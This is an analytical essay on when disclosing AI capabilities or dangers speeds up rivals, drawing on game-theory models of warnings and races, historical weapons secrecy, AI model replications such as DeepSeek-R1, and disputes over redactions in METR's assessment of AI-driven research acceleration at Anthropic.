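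The best evidence on how real firms respond comes from drug development. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual clinical trials and found that good news from a strong competitor tends to deter a firm, while good news from a weak one encourages it. This fits the models quite well. A weak competitor's success suggests that the problem is easier than it looked, and others can hope to close its lead. But strong and weak firms may work on different kinds of drugs, which could explain some of the difference.

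Competition affects which results firms report. Kao (2025) found that once a competitor's drug wins approval, a firm becomes 13 per cent less likely to report its own trial results. Rivals therefore see an unrepresentative sample of firms' trial results.

### A warning that also advertises

A laboratory that discovers a danger may want to warn defenders without revealing its progress to competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem, partly in response to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software.

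In the model, an AI laboratory may have proof that its system has a dangerous capability. If it publishes the proof, defenders reduce the danger, for instance by patching software. A rival laboratory also sees the publication and decides whether to make its next big investment on schedule or sooner.

The warning proves that the hazard exists but does not directly reveal the laboratory's progress. Because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often than early ones do, the rival infers that the laboratory is probably ahead. Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up, so this inference gives it more reason to hurry. (If the lead were too big to close, the same inference would discourage the rival, as in Kocourek's race.) But the proof of danger also gives the rival a reason not to hurry, because an accident would harm it too.

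Ding gives an example with invented numbers. One project in five yields proof of a hazard, and 70 per cent of those projects are advanced. A rival that hurries gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. Either way it loses 3, or 6 if it knows that the hazard is real. After a warning, the rival therefore hurries only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the laboratory is advanced.

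The laboratory gains 4 from giving a warning. Preparing the warning reduces its payoff by between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. If the rival hurries, an advanced laboratory loses 3, while a less advanced one loses 1 because it has a smaller lead to protect.

Now suppose 100 laboratories have proof of a hazard, and 70 of them are advanced. If the rival never reacted to warnings, every laboratory with a cost below 4 would give one. That is a third of each group, so 70 per cent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival should react. If the rival always reacted, advanced laboratories would warn only when their cost was below 1, and the others when it was below 3. Only 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival should ignore the warnings.

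The balance is in between, with the rival hurrying after 60.6 per cent of warnings. An advanced laboratory then warns if its cost is below 4 − 0.606 × 3, or 2.18, and a less advanced one if its cost is below 3.39. On average, advanced laboratories issue 12.7 warnings and the others issue 8.5. Exactly 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so the rival gains nothing by hurrying more or less often.

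In this equilibrium, 82 per cent of the advanced laboratories keep their proof secret, compared with 72 per cent of the others. If two laboratories had identical evidence and faced the same cost of 3, only the one that is behind would disclose it. Bhattacharya and Ritter found the opposite pattern, that the best-informed firms reveal most, because their investors pay for progress. In Ding's model, defenders respond only to the hazard and patch the software just as quickly whoever found the flaw, so an advanced laboratory gains nothing extra by warning them and has more to lose.

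### Paying for warnings

Suppose a government that wants more warnings offers a reward for them, raising the laboratory's gain from 4 to 5. If the rival hurried only as often as before, warnings from advanced laboratories would rise by 46 per cent and warnings from the others by 29 per cent. Advanced laboratories would then give 63 per cent of all warnings, and the rival would want to hurry after every one. As the rival hurries more often, some advanced laboratories stop giving warnings again. The balance returns when the rival hurries after 76 per cent of warnings and the advanced laboratories' share is back to 60 per cent.

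The reward has therefore produced more warnings and more pursuit per warning. An official who checked the published warnings would find them as accurate as before, and from the same mix of laboratories, and might conclude that the race had not changed. When hurrying is harder for some rivals than for others, the mix shifts slightly towards advanced laboratories, but by less than it would if the rivals didn't react. Ding suggests comparing the published warnings with confidential records of every test, held by an outside body.

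In the example, a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that hurries in response raises it by 4. Warnings reduce the risk overall only if the rival reacts to fewer than three-quarters of them. A gain of 5 is slightly too high. The safest gain is about 2.5, at which the rival reacts to 37.5 per cent of warnings.

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk when there is no outside reward for giving them. The laboratory gains from a warning only because an accident becomes less likely, while preparing the warning takes resources and may shrink its lead. It therefore warns only if it expects defenders to remove more risk than the rival adds. This reasoning fails if the laboratory receives a subsidy or useful publicity for warning. If a company wins customers by describing how dangerous its product is, its willingness to warn is not evidence that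 the warning helps. The reasoning also fails if the warning protects the company's own users while the faster race endangers other people.

Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, also favour limited rewards, but for a different reason. In their model, firms compete to be first to invest in a risky project, and each has some private evidence about whether the project is any good. Encouraging all the firms equally to disclose their evidence can backfire, especially when competition is severe, and a moderate subsidy works best. The model doesn't include accidents, so it supports caution about subsidies but not any of Ding's figures.

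### A confidential channel

Ding then gives laboratories the option of reporting to defenders privately, so that the rival sees nothing. A private report reaches fewer defenders, so it cuts the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and the laboratory's gain falls from 4 to 3.75.

The rival then pursues after only 8.3 per cent of public warnings, down from 60.6 per cent. An advanced laboratory that reports privately gives up 0.25 but avoids the risk of losing 3 if the rival reacts. If the rival reacted to more than one public warning in twelve, every advanced laboratory would report privately. Only less advanced laboratories would still warn in public, and the rival would have no reason to react to them. The rival therefore can't react to more than one public warning in twelve, and a larger reward doesn't change this limit if it applies equally to public and private reports.

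| | Public only, gain of 4 | Public only, gain of 7 | Public and confidential, gain of 4 for a public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 18.2% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Other laboratories that report | 28.3% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Public warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 60.0% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| Public warnings that trigger pursuit | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

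Adding the confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. About four-fifths of that larger reduction still comes from public warnings, which do more good once they provoke less pursuit. Even so, the chance of an accident in the example falls only from 3.6 per cent without any warnings to about 3.4 per cent with both channels. The sixfold improvement depends on the numbers chosen for the example, so it illustrates what a confidential channel could do and is not a forecast.

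The confidential channel has to stay secret, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Outsiders worked out much about Meltdown from the Linux patches before anyone announced it. In Ding's equilibrium, only advanced laboratories report privately, so a rival that learned only that a private report existed would know the sender was ahead. It would gain 4 by hurrying, whereas after a public warning it gains nothing on average. A leak would therefore give the rival more reason to hurry than a public warning would, so the organisation that runs the channel has to hide who uses it as well as what they report.

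### Is a race safer when everyone knows the score?

The models so far concern a single announcement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) compares whole races that differ in how much the teams know about each other. In its model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

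The paper assumes that all teams dislike losing to a rival equally, and it calls the strength of this dislike enmity. At an enmity of 1, teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 they don't care who wins.

Suppose two teams know everything about each other and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − 0.3. Winning is then worth s − 0.3 to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity. The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as s is no more than 0.3/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, but only 0.3 at an enmity of 1, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

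Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell that it is weak, so it has no special reason to take desperate risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were more or less in this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

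Either of the other two columns can be the safer one. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When they know each other's, the danger comes from close races, however capable the teams are. As the range of capability grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so secrecy about rivals becomes safer. When capability varies little and enmity is moderate, openness is safer, because a team that can see it is well behind stops cutting corners.

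In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is about 2.718 and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 73 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

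Openness looks better when luck plays a larger part in the race, which corresponds to a lower m. In one example with high enmity, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer if m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains very little, so two states that know they are level quickly restore their precautions, while a state that knows only that it is weak responds more slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody can tell which efforts will succeed, and does harm near the end, when small leads decide the race.

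They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Small gap between rivals | Large gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals' capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| **Rivals' capabilities public** | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower began to treat the American satellite as urgent only after that, and the United States launched one less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear bombs and set off no race. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles count as secrecy because he never backed them with evidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have avoided the American buildup if it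 had credibly shown what it had.

These cases fit the table but are weak evidence for the model. The model predicts how far states cut corners on safety, whereas the missile and space cases mostly show states spending more and moving faster. Sputnik also flew on a rocket that could carry a warhead to America, so the launch revealed a threat as well as a rival's position. If the Soviet Union had shown in 1957 how few missiles it had, it might have calmed the Americans, but they would also have learned that they could safely ignore Soviet threats.

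Both models also fix the number of competitors in advance, so they leave out the main effect of confirmation, which is to persuade someone to start or keep going. That effect could outweigh everything in the comparison. With an enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability of 1 and full information, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 42 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 67 per cent for five. An announcement that calmed the two existing teams but attracted three more would make the race more dangerous.

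The teams in these models also make a single choice and can't make agreements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers AI companies that choose their speed continuously and would all be better off going slowly. Each holds back because the other would start racing if it noticed cheating. Suppose the safe pace is 60 per cent of full speed and detection takes a year. A company that cheats by going at full speed then gains a lasting lead worth 0.4 years of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Longer detection delays make the agreement harder to keep, and if the danger is small compared with the extra profit from racing, any delay breaks it.

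Companies in this position can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before they release a product. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model would be safer knowing nothing, because they use information only to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies also use it to check that the others are keeping their word. The right advice about openness or secrecy therefore depends on whether the competitors have an agreement worth protecting, as well as on how much luck matters, how hostile the competitors are and how likely it is that new ones might enter.

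### Concealing and revealing weapons

Armed forces face the same choice with weapons and methods that work only while the enemy doesn't know about them, such as a new way of tracking submarines. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, call these clandestine capabilities. If a state reveals one, the adversary may find a countermeasure. If the state conceals it, the adversary doesn't know how strong the state is and sees no reason to make concessions. Most earlier writers thought that states had little incentive to reveal clandestine capabilities, but *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that this view needs qualifying for rivals who compete for years without fighting.

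According to Green and Long, a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it doubts that the adversary can respond effectively, or if it could duplicate the capability and so would lose less to a countermeasure.

Stealth aircraft illustrate the second condition well. In August 1980 the US Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not reliably intercept. He did not explain how. Ronald Reagan, who was running against President Jimmy Carter, accused the administration of giving away a secret to win votes. But the Soviet Union had spent enormous sums on radars and missiles and could not replace them quickly. It also already had part of the theory, because American designers had drawn on equations that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published in the 1960s, but it lacked a working aircraft.

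Some states reveal a weapon because they want a rival to respond. Mahnken writes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can conceal a system to delay countermeasures, or reveal part of it so that competitors spend money defending against something they don't fully understand. Partial disclosure is a milder tactic than Operation Shocker's false documents, but it carries some of the same risk, because a rival that studies a new weapon to defend against it may also learn how to build one.

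In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate a further danger, that the technology could spread. A state that weighs only its main adversary's reaction may overlook a third country that sees the demonstration and starts its own programme. That country's other neighbours would bear much of the harm, so the state deciding what to reveal has little reason to consider it.

Arms control makes secrecy harder to keep because states have to let others check what they are doing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to agreements. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. When no arrangement allows enough inspection without exposing states to too much danger, they keep arming even though they would all be better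 off with a treaty.

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons wanted access to sites that also housed Saddam Hussein's security forces, and the United States could use what they found to choose targets. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspections whether or not it was hiding weapons. Foreign governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, much as Flerov had taken American physicists' silence as a sign of a bomb project, but Iraq's behavior also had an innocent explanation.

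The problem is smaller when a state can check compliance without seeing anything else. The neutron test for warheads is meant to allow this, and Bush's proposed ban on testing hydrogen bombs would have needed no inspectors, because an outsider can detect an explosion from thousands of miles away. A promise not to do research is much harder to check this way, because somebody usually has to go inside a laboratory to find out what it has discovered.

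## What AI laboratories reveal when they report capabilities

AI companies have begun to let outsiders test what their models can do, and they publish some of the results. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular thing, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. Governments and defenders need the results to judge the danger. But when a result is positive, other developers also learn that a model can already do the thing tested.

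Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list this among the hazards of testing. They worry that results could spur investment in new weapons programmes or hacking, and they repeat the saying about the atomic bomb, citing Ord. They also warn that testers may give away part of the method, since someone could train a model on the test questions or copy the techniques, such as cleverly worded prompts, that testers use to draw out a capability.

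Those techniques matter because a model can have abilities that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's text-writing model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. A rival that already owns a similar model may therefore need little more than the news that a capability exists to obtain it. In the search model, such a rival has a very high L because it only has to try more prompts, while a developer without a comparable model has to build one first.

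Competitors can also learn from test results who is ahead, as they do from warnings in Ding's model. Shevlane and colleagues fear that a developer that learns it is behind will cut corners on safety. They sketch an illustrative policy for what developers might tell one another. Developers would promptly report alignment problems, in which a model does not behave as they intended, but would describe its training only in general terms. They would report a dangerous capability only once it passed a threshold, which could be set high, and would share more when they released the model.

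To illustrate the threshold's effect with invented numbers, suppose a rival thinks the leader's score on a test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The rival will cut corners to catch up if it comes to expect a score above 70.

| What the leader reports | Average score the rival then expects | How often the rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | The true score | 30% |
| Whether it has passed 80 | 90 if it has | 20% |
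| Whether it has passed 50 | 75 if it has | 50% |
| Whether it has passed 30 | 65 if it has | Never |

A high threshold provokes the rival less often than exact scores would, which supports the advice. But a middle threshold is worse than full disclosure, and a low one doesn't provoke the rival because it reveals so little about the lead. A low threshold would also warn defenders sooner but tell them less about how serious the danger was.

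In practice, companies disclose more than this. They usually publish a "system card" with each new model, which describes its tests and often gives exact scores. Some cards also estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Exact figures help researchers follow progress towards a danger, and Shevlane and colleagues themselves recommend tests that produce them. But a rival can use the same figures as a target.

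Companies more often withhold the evidence behind their conclusions about risk. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) saw both the redacted and full drafts of an Anthropic report on whether its models might commit sabotage. The following year, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI doing AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it depended on a staff survey with a small sample. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

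### What a replication can prove

The announcement of a result is only one possible reason that a rival soon matches it, though people tend to credit the announcement. The rival may also have used clues in what the leader published, trained its own model on answers collected from the leader's model, or already been working on the same thing.

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. That August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica that cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full version in November. Gokaslan and Cohen worked from OpenAI's paper, so their success showed that a competent team could replicate the model with the paper, but not that it could have done so knowing only that the model existed.

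In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier of the research group Rethink Priorities, traces GPT-3's imitators through a study of nine such models. DeepMind finished training Gopher by the end of 2020, about seven months after OpenAI's paper. Huawei announced PanGu-α in April 2021, and Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022.

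These dates are a poor measure of the effect of confirmation, because OpenAI had disclosed much more than a result. Its paper also gave GPT-3's size and design, the mix of training text and the main training settings. Cottier found that the greatest obstacle for followers was getting enough computing power, followed by a lack of engineering skill. Meta's engineers had the paper and plenty of computers, but hardware failures still forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months.

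Knowing that GPT-3 worked probably helped some teams get funding, since a training run on that scale cost millions of dollars. But the gains from larger models were visible before GPT-3. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably as they grow, and the next month Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model, about a tenth the size of GPT-3. DeepMind could hardly have trained Gopher so soon if it hadn't already had skilled people and computers. Access to GPT-3's outputs explains little of the followers' progress, because they trained mainly on text written by people.

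DeepMind also waited a year to announce Gopher. The announcement in December 2021 made it seem that DeepMind had taken more than eighteen months to catch up, when it had taken seven. Publication dates can therefore make rivals look much slower than they are.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI hid more of the method when it introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school pupils, it solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full text.

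The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it published the finished version, R1, which matched o1 on the same exam. It also released a paper on the method and R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

DeepSeek's researchers started with a general language model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each problem several times, and training made it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for that problem. They gave an experimental version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of reasoning, and its first-attempt score on the exam still rose from 16 to 71 per cent.

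DeepSeek had already published this training technique in February 2024, seven months before o1. It therefore had the most important tool, but may have lacked a reason to rely on it so heavily until o1's scores provided one. The calculation used earlier for Schrottenloher's quantum circuits roughly limits how strongly the timing of DeepSeek's preview can support this explanation. That timing is at most 4.2 times as likely if DeepSeek began its search after o1 as if it had been searching steadily since February. Assuming even odds beforehand, the probability that o1 started the search is at most 81 per cent.

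Alibaba, Google and Moonshot, another Chinese company, also released reasoning models by 20 January 2025. The release of so many within about four months makes it more likely that o1 prompted some of them, although better general models to build on had also become available that year.

OpenAI had disclosed its general method as well as its results. Its announcement said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and that the model improved with more training and more time to think. The announcement also included several full examples of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek therefore knew what kind of method to try and roughly what a successful model's reasoning looked like.

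Some clues were misleading. Many outsiders had read OpenAI's earlier research and guessed that o1 searched through a branching tree of possible steps or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek's researchers tried both ideas without success, according to their paper. A rival that trusted either guess would have lost time, like the rival in the model that follows a true detail to the wrong method.

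DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI told reporters in January 2025 that it had evidence of this. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but said that the web pages it had collected included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, a rival could collect the model's answers but not the steps that led to them, which should have limited the gain.

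Other researchers soon repeated DeepSeek's method on small, freely available models, once for about $30. Their success suggests that the method works without o1's outputs, but many of them used Alibaba's Qwen models, which weakens the evidence because those models can improve even with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that one Qwen model gained 29 points on a mathematics test when rewarded for correct answers and 21 points when rewarded at random. The model must already have had much of the ability, and nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly where it came from.

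Mark Chen of OpenAI, who had little reason to flatter a competitor, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. That seems about right. DeepSeek took most of its method from its own earlier work, and o1 gave it a good reason to hurry and a rough direction. Distillation may also have helped, but nobody has measured how much.

### How long a lead lasts in late 2026

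Models whose weights anyone can download are now only a few months behind the best closed models, as Schneier noted when arguing against a pause in cryptography research.

That gap reflects everything that helps a follower, including published research, distillation, and competence, so it doesn't measure how much confirmation alone helps. A company may also have used a model internally for months before releasing it, and open-weight developers are further behind its current internal models than its released ones. Defenders can still use the gap as a rough limit on how long they have to prepare. If a company releases a model that can find dangerous flaws, defenders may have only a few months before anyone can download a model as good at hacking.

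### The Mythos Preview announcement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious software flaws. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. Ding points out that the announcement included a summary of Mythos's benchmark scores, while Anthropic reported the unpatched flaws privately through coordinated disclosure. The announcement therefore showed rivals how good the model was without revealing to attackers where the flaws were.

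Software makers can check a reported flaw themselves, so they did not need the scores in order to act. The scores did help persuade everyone else that the danger was general and that more flaws would follow, and they were also good publicity. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which suggests that he had noticed what it conveyed about a competitor.

Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. It would be easy to call this a response to Mythos, but the programme had been running since February, and OpenAI was presumably developing stronger models of its own. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Nor can they separate what OpenAI inferred from the warning from what it simply read in the scores. (The Navier–Stokes episode is clearer, because OpenAI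 itself says that a rumour made it start.)

Even if Mythos did prompt the expansion, it would not be a clear case of pursuit, because giving more defenders access to an existing model is different from speeding up the next one. Evidence of pursuit would have to come from OpenAI's research, such as a training run moved up in the week after 7 April, and no public document records one.

### METR's redacted assessment

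A company can report that its model found a software flaw without revealing how. Reporting that AI is speeding up AI research is much harder to do safely, because evidence of how fast the research is going may also show a rival how to go faster.

METR examined this question at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. The team studied surveys, staffing, computing use and the test scores of released and unreleased models. Mowshowitz adds that the team saw forecasts for a future model. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it had not asked to.

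METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

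The remaining evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. METR's main analysis of test scores gives a speed-up of about 1.9 times. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's conclusion rests on more than these scores, but readers can't tell how much the hidden evidence should narrow the range. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

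Rivals still learned from the assessment that a leading company was getting much faster with help from AI, and that METR had ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. The table of redactions might also show them which subjects Anthropic considers worth hiding. The strongest rivals probably gained little from this, because they use their own models for research and can measure the results. A government or a smaller company still deciding whether to invest would have learned more.

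### What the redactions cost

*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter dated 4 December from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland to a committee of the British Parliament, defends the redactions on the grounds that the omitted information is highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White refuses to give the committee the full assessment or the missing parts, but accepts that this makes METR's work hard to verify and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

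The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted the case for not publishing commercial secrets but said it did not rule out showing them to Parliament. He also said the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

Anthropic's two reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, because a company that wants to slow a dangerous race and one that wants to protect its lead would both hide whatever helps rivals. Byrne's request makes the reasons slightly easier to distinguish, because a committee that kept the document secret would not be helping any competitor. Anthropic could still reasonably fear a leak, which becomes more likely with each additional reader.

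The danger from rivals explains some other omissions less well. Brinsa notes that the risk report Anthropic published in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. The version METR read in private gave a central estimate just below two and described this as more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. It is hard to see how publishing that sentence would have helped a rival build anything, but it would have shown the public that the company was much closer to a factor of two than the published wording implied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

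Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had made the broader case for openness in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditors "verifying" that an AI company is safe. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to check. If experts reach their judgments in private, other scientists can't find the mistakes, and standards can't develop. AI evaluators don't yet have the publicly agreed methods that let accountants audit private books.

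That argument is strongest for evaluation methods and evidence about how models behave. It is weaker for training details, which matter to a rival even if few outsiders could learn much about safety from them. METR's assessment is difficult because both kinds of evidence bear on the same conclusion.

Delaying publication would ease the trade-off. If followers are only months behind, many of today's training secrets should be of little use to them in a year or two, and Anthropic could then publish much of what it removed. It could commit to the full text now by publishing a hash of it. But a delayed release can't help anyone decide what to do in the meantime, and those decisions are urgent if METR is right about the pace of AI progress.

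### Comparing the schemes on offer

A company that doesn't want to publish everything has several other options, and it can combine them:

| Scheme | What rivals learn | What defenders learn | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to a government | Nothing, unless it leaks | Whatever officials pass on | Little or nothing at first |
| Embedded assessors with limited redaction | The main conclusions, and perhaps which evidence is sensitive | How serious the risk is, but seldom how to repair a particular flaw | An independent verdict that it can only partly check |
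| Staged access | That the capability exists, and usually how good it is | Those with access can use the model to find and repair flaws | The company's own description |
| Keeping a model internal | Little beyond rumours and what staff let slip | Nothing, unless the company tells them | Little or nothing |

A confidential report to a government is the easiest way to warn somebody without alerting rivals. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a clearing house to which developers would report dangerous capabilities. Officials would assess each report and pass it to the agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. In Ding's model, such a private channel makes even public warnings less provocative. But the channel fails badly if rivals discover who has used it, and citizens cannot tell whether their government acted.

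The reliability of such reporting depends on whether companies are willing to take part. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In a written answer of 3 December, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before release. Both statements can be true if testing is voluntary, because a company could have a good relationship with the institute and still withhold a model. California, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

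Embedded assessors can tell the public more than a confidential report would. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access like that of employees and would publish their results. Anthropic can't veto those results and may require only narrow redactions. These terms restrict Anthropic more than those of METR's November assessment, which let the company remove anything non-public. But Anthropic could still remove the same evidence under the narrower rule if it classed it all as useful to rivals, so the change in wording may matter less than it seems. METR will also have to keep Anthropic's trust, because Anthropic decides how much METR sees.

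Staged access is the only scheme in the table that gives defenders the capability itself, as Project Glasswing did with Mythos Preview. It suits software flaws well, because defenders can use the same model an attacker would and find the flaws first. But a company has to explain why it is restricting a model, which confirms that the model is powerful. The chosen defenders also get an advantage over everyone not invited, including small and foreign firms that run the same software.

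When a laboratory keeps a model internal, rivals have no outputs to train on and no scores to aim for. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company would also wait at least six weeks before starting to train its next model. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and the company moved more than 100 technical staff to such work.

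These steps have different effects on a race. A developer that delays training slows down, and rivals who hear about it know they have a little longer to catch up or to take more care. A developer that only delays a release can keep using the model in its own research. METR's assessment suggests this could matter a lot, since it found that AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration. Competitors would then see fewer signs of progress while the leader moved further ahead.

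The best combination depends on who can act on the information. Software makers can repair a flaw without anyone else knowing about it, so private reports and staged access are mostly sufficient. A faster pace of AI research can't be patched, and only governments, the companies themselves and voters can respond to it. They need evidence they can trust before they agree to burdensome measures. Secrecy about acceleration therefore does more harm than secrecy about a flaw, and it does the most harm when the company also keeps its best models to itself, because outsiders then can't judge its progress from a released product.
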